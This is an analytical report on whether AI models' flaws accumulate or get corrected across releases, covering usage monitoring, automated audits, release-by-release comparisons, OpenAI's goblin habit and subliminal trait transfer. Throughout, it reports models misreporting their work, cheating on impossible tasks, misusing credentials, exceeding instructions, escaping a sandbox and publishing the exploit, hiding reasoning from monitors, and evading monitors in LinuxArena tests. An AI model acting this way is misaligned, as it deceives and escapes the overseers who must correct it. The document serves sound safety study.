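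All this happened before the model reached the public, so a release history that lists only public models would not show the flaw. But OpenAI does not say how often the model misbehaved before or after the changes, and several weeks of limited use would probably not reveal a rare failure. The model's past actions were also harder to correct than the model itself. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, and the leak was harmless in this case, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and used it in their own record-setting entries.

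### Searching for unknown failures

OpenAI noticed those failures because it was watching a few users closely. ChatGPT has too many conversations for people to read, so *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses users' reactions as a guide. An AI judge searches past conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood is getting worse. Without being told which faults to expect, it then assesses whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. Other steps group the findings into common themes.

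Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro, and ChatGPT neither asked what the user meant nor suggested a backup before supplying code that deleted whole rows. The judge could recognise the mistake only because the user later reported that all the data was gone. In another, ChatGPT spent hours promising to deliver work that it could not do in the background.

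In a check, the method recovered known differences between models from the conversations alone. For example, it found that GPT-5 had a less warm tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. Stronger judges also did better. GPT-5 found more of the real problems than o3, which found more than o1, and GPT-5's severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. If that trend continues, *d* could rise as models improve.

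But even if violations are twice as common in conversations where the mood worsens, most of them can still occur in conversations where nobody gets upset. If one conversation in five shows a worsening mood, for example, those conversations contain only a third of all violations. The method is also poorly suited to faults that users enjoy, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

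OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a way to do some of this searching before release. The company takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's last reply with one from the new model, and searches the new replies for bad behaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and compared predicted with actual rates for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7. Models also seemed unable to tell these replays from real use, though they recognised conventional tests almost every time.

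OpenAI found only one new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations it analysed, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The new method would have caught this before release. One new kind in seven months is a low rate, and about as close as any published figure comes to measuring *a*. But it covers only what OpenAI's audits could recognise in chat. In simulated coding work inside the company, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

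The method also can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At a hundred million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost 500 times daily. OpenAI therefore still relies on deliberate attempts to provoke rare and severe failures.

### Models that find the corrections

AI models have begun to devise corrections as well as find faults. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. For each, it searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and used the results to improve the next attempt. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. For instance, a method that raises a model's score from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes 75% of the gap.

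Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, without harming the abilities that Anthropic measured. The best ones also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception they closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers. The comparison is not fair, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results, but it does show how useful it is to iterate quickly.

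Anthropic also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and found one that closed 65% of the gap with just over 2,000 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full procedure, reached 72%.

If these results carry over to ordinary development, corrections will take much less work and *r* could rise quickly. However, Anthropic chose failures that already had good tests, and it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Claude also tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts. Opus 4.8, which is also a Claude model, found these attempts.

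### When people can no longer check

Leike himself says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because, as Hubinger also argues, people can still read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, Leike expects improving the models to feel like chasing a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 working on tasks that people find hard to judge and made little progress.

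He thinks developers can avoid facing this problem directly. They only need a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they have good reason to trust. Human researchers could still check its work because it would be in their own field, and the model could then work out how to align its superhuman successors. The optimistic case therefore has to hold only until the model takes over this research, provided it really is trustworthy.

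Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (April 2025) proposes that developers run many different alignment audits during training. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the likely cause, retrains the model from an earlier stage, and repeats this until the warnings stop. *Putting up Bumpers* concedes that each repetition selects to some extent for models that pass the audits, so a model that finally passes may just be good at evading them.

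The chance that a model that passes its audits is misaligned depends heavily on the quality of the training, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the audits miss 5% of misaligned models and pass every aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in twenty does, almost half of the models that pass are misaligned. A long series of failed attempts suggests that success is rare, so it should make the developer less confident in the model that eventually passes.

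The plan's main protection is at least half a dozen largely independent audits. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that AI systems working as researchers and auditors will provide this independence. Models that share weights, training data and training methods may make the same mistakes, even if none of them is deceptive. If three auditors each miss 20% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of flaws get past all three. But if models of their kind can't detect one flaw in ten, at least 10% get past all three, and a fourth similar auditor would miss that 10% too.

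Human reviewers can catch some of these shared errors because they make different mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to become harder, since training models for human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they overlook. They also question whether developers can rely on trial and error at all. Physicists believed for decades in the luminiferous aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light waves, but this did little harm before experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. A company that overconfidently judges a powerful model to be safe could deploy it and might discover the error only through a catastrophe. OpenAI could learn from its long-running model because it noticed the failures early and they did little damage.

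## The case that flaws become rarer while the danger grows

Some people accept much of the optimists' evidence and agree that newer models misbehave less often. They still expect the danger to grow, because each remaining failure can do more damage and people give the models many more chances to fail.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives a short version of this view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He drew the graphs from intuition. He thinks that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned, including at following their specifications, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Developers haven't fully solved dishonesty, reward hacking or resistance to deliberate attack, and models are still far from reliable enough for high-stakes work. Alignment researchers have traditionally studied one model in one conversation,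 but developers now need to align and monitor systems with vast numbers of agents.

Barak expects alignment research to take many rounds of experiments, and he disagrees with people who think current models are already aligned well enough to take it over. He says the work can't wait for AI to solve the problem, because people will meanwhile use models for more and more consequential tasks.

He finds it especially encouraging that models' alignment is still improving even though they have arguably outgrown reliable human supervision. He connects this to the lack of significant scheming or collusion among models, which lets developers use one model to monitor another. He warns that if models did start to scheme, developers would struggle even to measure their alignment.

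### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

In April 2026 Anthropic made a similar judgement about a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. It said that, of all the models it had released, this one was the best aligned, by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension it could measure, but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, for defensive work.

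Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide. Such a guide is more careful than a novice but may still put clients in greater danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places. Anthropic gives three reasons why the same could be true of a capable model. It can do more harm when it acts badly. It often solves problems in ways an average user wouldn't think of, which makes casual oversight harder. Because it usually does well, people also give it more freedom and more powerful tools, and watch it less closely.

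Early versions of Mythos Preview took unwanted actions less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, but some of those actions were serious. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation job, it ended all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a test, a simulated user told another version to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Other versions searched a computer's memory for login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

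Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all from early versions of the model. Its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, and none from the final version. Every version scored as safer than Opus 4.6 on tests of the model's tendencies alone, so Anthropic attributes the added risk to new abilities and uses.

The improvement did not extend to every situation. When outside testers started the model partway through a task in which it already appeared to be sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

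In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic separately assessed how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite the safeguards. It judged the overall risk very low, but higher than for previous models. A much more capable model with the same tendencies would probably get an even higher risk rating. Anthropic therefore concluded that keeping risk low requires faster progress on safeguards and training.

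### How total harm can rise while failures become rarer

The expected-harm calculation from the start of this report shows how this can happen. Suppose a new model fails a tenth as often per task as the old one, but people give it fifty times as many tasks and the average failure does twice as much harm. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 50 million | 50 times as many |
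| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | a tenth |
| Expected failures | 100 | 500 | 5 times as many |
| Average harm per failure | 1 unit | 2 units | twice as much |
| Total expected harm | 100 units | 1,000 units | 10 times as much |
| Expected harm per 10,000 tasks | 1 unit | 0.2 units | a fifth |

To keep the total harm from rising, the new model would have to fail a hundredth as often as the old one.

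The new model is the better choice for any given task, because its expected harm per task is a fifth of the old model's. But it also does fifty times as much useful work, so the total expected harm is ten times as high. People might reasonably accept that increase if the failures are small and repairable, as they accept more road accidents when many more people drive. This reasoning fails if one of the failures could be a catastrophe.

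The average can also hide such a failure. The new model's 500 failures could consist of 499 that do one unit of harm each and one that does 501. A developer who examined a few dozen of them would probably conclude that failures were no worse than before.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's published risk ratings changed little until August 2026. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from models in use that summer as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic described the risk from Opus 4.6 in almost the same words in February 2026. After Mythos Preview, the ratings stayed at "very low" but often came with a comparison. In June, for example, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Sonnet 5 as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

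Anthropic raised its overall risk rating to "low" in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and kept that rating when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. The company said it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, some of which had led to attacks on real websites. It believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

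So the August rating is weaker evidence of growing danger than the April judgement, because it mainly reflects Anthropic's lower confidence in its own assessment. In April Anthropic named specific ways a more capable model could do more harm.

Lower confidence can still justify a much higher estimate of risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer argues the chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000, but there is a 1% chance that the arguments are wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then about 11 in 100,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the arguments are wrong.

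Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this uncertainty justifies a rating of "low". He adds that Anthropic had already rated one component, the risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose, as low, so the total could not be "very low". He also objects that Anthropic's misalignment analysis focuses on deliberate harm and leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. If he is right, the analysis misses part of the danger of giving capable models more freedom, since a model with wide access can do a lot of damage by accident.

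### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the sources, these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

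OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow more security work.

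The sources are anonymous and the article gives no failure rates, so it supports the claim that danger is growing better than the claim that failures are becoming rarer. It also gives a reason to doubt the second claim, since sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. If they do this often, observed misbehaviour could be falling partly because monitors can see less of it.

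Anthropic's point about internal use matters when estimating expected harm. Keeping a model from the public reduces the number of tasks it does and prevents most outside misuse, but the company's staff may still use it widely, close to the company's code and training systems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one such model, which Anthropic used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

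A developer can also limit exposure by releasing a model more slowly. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had always planned to act if it felt capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment.

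### Better safeguards and faster discovery

The table above leaves out safeguards, which can stop a failure from doing harm. Including them means multiplying the expected harm by the share that they fail to prevent. If they prevented half the harm from the old model and prevent 95% of the harm from the new one, the expected harm is 50 units for both models, instead of ten times higher for the new one.

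Anthropic's tests of its monitoring suggest that improvements on this scale are hard to achieve. One of them, LinuxArena, measures how often a model can complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in up to 15% of attempts against the monitor Anthropic was using at the time, which was based on Opus 4.6. By September Anthropic had upgraded the monitor to Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Mythos 5.1 still succeeded against the new monitor in 22% of attempts with extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on.

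The better monitor therefore roughly kept up with the better model. But if the share of harm that gets past safeguards stays level, total harm still grows with use and severity. In the illustrative example, that share has to fall tenfold to cancel the increase. The test also measures only how well Mythos 5.1 can hide something, not how often it would try to in ordinary work.

One advantage of greater exposure is that developers find rare flaws sooner. If a model misbehaves once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. Five million monitored tasks would have over a 99% chance of including at least one case, although the monitor would still have to recognise it.

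Mythos Preview is an example of this. Before wide internal use began, Anthropic spent 24 hours running about a dozen kinds of alignment checks on an early version. It found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, but missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only in later monitored use. The checks included too few long tasks, and many of the worst behaviours were too rare to show up in a small sample. Anthropic changed the training several times in response and did not see the same severe misbehaviour in the final version.

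This is good evidence that exposure can help developers correct flaws, but they learned of these flaws only after the model had acted. Although the researchers could rerun the evaluation jobs the model had stopped, they could not rule out that someone had copied the exploit details it had posted online.

### Why the first two views can both be partly right

The number of flaws can rise while the rate of failure falls. Suppose an old model has ten flaws that each appear once in 10,000 tasks, and a new one has a hundred flaws that each appear once in a million. The new model has ten times as many flaws but fails a tenth as often. Whether flaws seem to be accumulating therefore depends on whether one counts distinct flaws or failures per task.

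Neither measure shows how many serious failures people can recover from. Garriga-Alonso's optimism depends on people being able to fail many times and recover. If the damage from each failure keeps growing, repeated recovery becomes less plausible even if failures are rare, and developers have a stronger reason to delay a model until its safeguards improve.

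## What measurements across releases show

Anthropic released more than ten Claude models between February and November 2026 and usually compared each new model's behaviour with that of earlier ones. These comparisons, along with a few studies by outsiders, give some idea of whether newer models behave better. They can't show how many unintended properties a model has, because they only cover behaviour that somebody thought to measure.

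### How the automated audit works

Anthropic's automated behavioural audit starts from handwritten descriptions of situations that might bring out bad behaviour. An investigator model acts out each situation with the tested model by writing the system prompt, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the tested model uses. It can also write the beginning of the tested model's reply, to see whether the model continues in the same way, and it can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores what the tested model did.

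According to the online notes *Automated Behavioral Audit*, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions on Claude Mythos Preview from about 1,150 descriptions and scored roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. By September 2026 the audit had grown to about 4,100 sessions per model from about 2,100 scenarios. The scores cover cooperation with misuse, misleading the user and risky actions on the model's own initiative. They also cover excessive unhelpfulness, so a model can't get a perfect result by refusing everything.

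Because the investigator reacts to what the tested model does, it can keep probing a weakness as a persistent human tester would. It also means that no two models go through quite the same conversations, so some of the difference between their scores is chance. If one model shows a fault in 41 of 4,100 sessions (1%) and its successor shows it in 33, that drop of a fifth could easily be luck. The audit is also too small to catch very rare faults reliably.

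### Comparisons between models in 2026

The table below lists Anthropic's published comparisons after Opus 4.5, the last model in the steep improvement of 2025. The technology site allthings.how summarised the result for Opus 4.7. The last two results come from Anthropic's launch announcements, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026).

| New model | Compared with | Result on alignment | Source |
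|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Similar low rate of misaligned behaviour overall, with some increases | Anthropic, February |
| Mythos Preview | All earlier releases | Best so far, by a significant margin | Anthropic, April |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Modestly better, but behind Mythos Preview | allthings.how |
| Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview | Anthropic, June |
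| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Better on most measures, with a few minor regressions | Anthropic, June |
| Opus 5 | Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 | Best so far | Anthropic, July |
| Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than the other two | Anthropic, September |
| Opus 5.5 | All models tested | Best so far | Anthropic, September |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 | As good or better on most measures | Anthropic, September |

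Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each set a new record, and most models released between them fell short of the latest record. The best available behaviour therefore improved during the year, but a customer who switched to each new model on release would sometimes have moved to a slightly worse one.

Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5, the model released immediately before it, but better than Mythos 5, the previous model in the same product line. Whether it counts as a regression therefore depends on which of the two it is compared with. Opus 5.5 scored better than all three, but it came out only three weeks after Mythos 5.1, probably too soon for Anthropic to have noticed any regression and trained a new model in response. Companies develop several models at once, so the order of release is a poor guide to which models benefited from what the company learned from earlier ones.

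At least for behaviour the audit covers, the pattern fits better with correction keeping up with new flaws than with flaws accumulating. If flaws the audit can detect were accumulating from model to model, the newest models should not keep getting the best results so far. But the results would look much the same if Anthropic were removing detectable flaws while undetectable ones accumulated, as in the simple balance with *p* = 0.

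### Why scores from different system cards don't form one series

Scores taken from each model's own system card do not form a reliable trend, because Anthropic keeps changing the audit. The number of scenarios nearly doubled between April and September. Before releasing Opus 5.5, Anthropic also broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists contents that include parts on sandbox escapes and on publishing harmful software packages. The card for Mythos 5.1, ten weeks older, has no headings for either.

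An invented example shows what can go wrong when the mix of scenarios changes between audits. Three models are tested on chat scenarios and on scenarios with tools. Half of the scenarios in the old audit involve tools, compared with three-quarters in the new one. The figures are rates of misbehaviour.

| Model | Chat | Tools | Old audit | New audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
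| B | 3% | 4% | 3.5% | 3.75% |
| C | 8% | 2% | 5.0% | 3.5% |

The developer finds that B is better than A on the old audit, and later that C is better than B on the new audit. These two results don't show that C is better than A, and on the old audit C is the worst of the three. B's score also rises from 3.5% on the old audit to 3.75% on the new one, although B itself hasn't changed.

Changing the judge model causes a similar problem. If a new judge detects subtle dishonesty that the old one missed, every model's score gets worse. Scores from different cards would then show a decline even if the models had not become less honest.

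Anthropic has good reasons to update the audit, since a test that never changes stops finding anything new, but the updates make scores from different versions hard to compare. The usual solution is to run older models through the new version too, and to compare models only within one system card. This gives reliable comparisons over a few months. Comparisons over a year or more have to be pieced together from several cards, each using a somewhat different version of the audit.

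In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal signals to estimate how often each of four models treated an audit scenario as a test and let this affect a real choice. The share was 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much to discount a good audit score.

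### What an overall score can hide

Mythos 5.1 regressed slightly overall, with some behaviors getting worse and others improving. Anthropic found that it cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was quicker to believe users who said they had permission but couldn't prove it. But it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit limits, invent input it had not received, or falsely claim that it had finished a task.

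This is a change for the worse for someone worried about criminals using the model, but it may well be an improvement for a company that leaves the model to work alone on the company's code. The overall score depends on how much weight each kind of behaviour gets.

Mythos 5.1 also made fewer false claims about its work, but it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a system prompt told it to assert something false, it more often went along if it judged the lie to be fairly harmless. It declined to answer fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

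A score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones can stay level while people receive many more wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the rest. If its successor answers 57 correctly and 27 wrongly, both models score 30, but the successor gives 35% more wrong answers.

For Opus 5.5, some of the details differ even more clearly from the overall result. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the model did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in the audit. Anthropic says it is much less likely to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed its limits. But when Anthropic separately tested the model as an agent, without the product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison.

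In the same tests, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate. The two results may have the same cause, because a model that is less likely to treat security requests as malicious will help more defenders and more attackers. Anthropic may have deliberately accepted some of this change, which would make that part a trade-off rather than an unintended property. The test results alone don't show whether it did.

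Results were also mixed in multi-turn conversations. Opus 5.5 handled conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5, but did worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. It had several regressions even though its audit score was the best so far.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

Anthropic also gave the next two Opus models impossible coding tasks, on which Opus 4.5 had still cheated often. allthings.how reports these results:

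| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks, default | 45% | 45% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 was no less likely to cheat by default, but it was far better at following an instruction not to. This helps users who know to add the instruction, but without it the model still cheats almost half the time when it can't succeed honestly.

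All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have had as few as 40 attempts per condition. If it did, the true default rate for either model could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%, and the results would be weak evidence that the rate was unchanged. The fall from 37.5% to 12.5% would be a fall from 15 cases of cheating to 5, which is unlikely to be chance, but the numbers would be too small to measure the improvement precisely.

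Impossible tasks exaggerate how often a user would meet the problem, since most real tasks have a solution. They are still useful for explaining why a rate of cheating has fallen. A more capable model cheats less on ordinary tasks partly because it can solve more of them. No model can solve an impossible task, so these tasks test whether the model also cheats less when it fails.

### Old and new training environments

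Anthropic also looks for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, when models practise tasks in artificial settings. The share of training episodes in which a model misreported its own work fell from about 0.45% for Opus 4.6 to 0.20% for Fable 5. This agrees with the audit's finding that newer models make fewer false claims about finished work.

The fall is large, but a rate of 0.20% still means 2,000 false reports per million episodes. The two models were trained at different times, and part of the fall may come from differences in their tasks.

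The measured rate of misuse of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, depends heavily on the choice of environments. Mythos 5.1's rate of flagged misuse was zero in the oldest environments and 0.43%, including unsuccessful attempts, across its full mix of environments. All the flagged cases must therefore have come from newer environments, where the rate was higher than 0.43%. If the oldest environments made up half of the mix, for example, the rate in the other half would be 0.86%.

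A developer that tracked only the oldest environments would conclude it had solved the problem. Earlier corrections may have taught the models how to behave in those environments without removing the wider tendency. Alternatively, the newer environments may offer more opportunities to misuse a credential, so a model with the same tendency shows it more often. Some of the newer tasks may also be faulty and push the model towards a forbidden route.

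Opus 4.5's cheating results differed in a similar way between familiar problems and impossible tasks. In both cases, a test built from known failures gave a much better result than newer or harder tests. Old tests are good for checking whether a known flaw has come back, but they are a poor measure of how many flaws arrive with new tasks, which is the quantity *a* in the simple balance.

### Evidence from outside the developers

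Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 itself, and chooses what to measure and what to publish. Outside testers sometimes find things that the company's tests miss. During external testing, an Anthropic partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity.

Parikh's study of September 2026 covers four years of releases, a longer period than any system card covers. The rate at which models gave in to pressure fell from 43% to 23%. Over the same years, the models' answers grew more alike, and they went from tending to agree with leading questions to tending to resist them.

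The first of these changes is an improvement, but resisting leading questions can be as much of a fault as agreeing with them. If a user asks "Isn't it true that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain?", the right answer is yes. On a test that only includes leading questions with false premises, a model that became more resistant would score higher, even if it had also started to reject true statements.

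The growing similarity between models' answers is harder to classify because it isn't a fault in any single answer. A developer who tests one model at a time would have no reason to notice it. It matters when people ask a second model to check the first, because it adds to Bowkis and colleagues' concern that the two may make the same mistakes.

In May 2026, Huang and colleagues published tests of 49 models and found that restraint in giving advice fell between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but the average score did not show the drop. For example, if a model improves by 5 points on each of four traits and gets worse by 15 on a fifth, its average still rises by one point.

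Results from a single setting can mislead in the same way. GPT-5.5's regression appeared in OpenAI's simulated coding work, where a model can do more damage than in the chats most people see.

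## Whether new models inherit the flaws of old ones

Comparing releases shows whether a flaw has become more or less common, but not where it came from. The origin matters because old flaws can accumulate only if new models inherit them. If new models inherited no flaws, *r* and *p* in the simple balance would both equal 1, and with ten new flaws per release the total would stay at ten instead of reaching 56 after twenty releases.

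Developers reuse a great deal when they build a new model. They may continue training an existing model's weights, train a new model on text that an older one wrote, use an older model to score the new one's answers, or keep the same rewards and training tasks. Any of these can pass on a flaw. Training from scratch removes a flaw that exists only in the old weights, but a faulty reward or task can produce the same flaw in the new model.

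### Continued training of the same weights

When a developer trains an existing model further, the new version starts with all of the old one's flaws. For example, Tülu 3's accidental habits mostly survived two later rounds of training.

Repeated training can also strengthen a tendency. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave open models traits such as superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, then retrained them over many cycles. In one experiment, the researchers trained the models on pairs of answers, always marking the newer model's answer as better than the original model's. The trait often grew, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, but it mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the original weights. Users don't always prefer the newest model's answers, so the experiment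 exaggerates the pressure on a chatbot that a company keeps updating from user preferences.

Developers can also correct a flaw by going back to earlier weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning that February. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic changed the training tasks and resumed from weights it had saved before the model learned these habits. Going back loses little work when someone notices a habit within days, but much more when the habit is discovered after release.

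### The goblins

The overuse of the word "goblin" by OpenAI's models is the best-documented case of a habit passing through several releases. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not look alarming at the time.

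The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. In its system prompt, the model was instructed to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

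The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex to compare training answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as the words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread such a habit further:

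1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal habit.
3. The habit becomes more common in the answers the model writes during training.
4. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the habit.

The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were part of the same habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

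OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and other creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, never to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". It also published a command that lets users remove this instruction.

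People who think flaws accumulate can point out that the habit outlived the personality that first encouraged it. It also lasted from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 even though users noticed it early, and a less conspicuous habit might have lasted longer. People who think flaws are corrected faster than they arise can reply that OpenAI found the cause once it compared the relevant answers, and then removed it. The investigation also gave the company new tools for tracing other habits. For those who worry mainly about severity, mentioning goblins is harmless, but the same loop could reinforce a harmful habit.

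OpenAI's account shows that a habit can pass from one release to the next, but it does not establish how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from older models' answers and how much from rewards.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

OpenAI could filter out goblins because the word is easy to find. But Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can also pass through data that contains no reference to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the published version. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to prefer a particular animal or tree, such as owls, and had this "teacher" produce only numbers. They then trained a "student" copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers. When asked about its preferences, the student named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose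 teacher had no favourite.

The preference also passed from teacher to student through computer code. More seriously, a student model trained on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher began to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, probably because the same weights affect many behaviours at once. Training a model to favour owls also slightly changes which numbers it tends to write. When a copy of the original model learns to write those numbers, the easiest change to its weights partly resembles the one that made the teacher favour owls. A model with different weights can learn the same numbers without its weights changing in a similar way.

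For successive releases, much depends on how similar two models have to be for a trait to pass between them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested far more combinations, mostly on small models, and found some transfer. The table gives the second paper's results for number data and Pythia models with 160 million weights. A run counts as a success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did.

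| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
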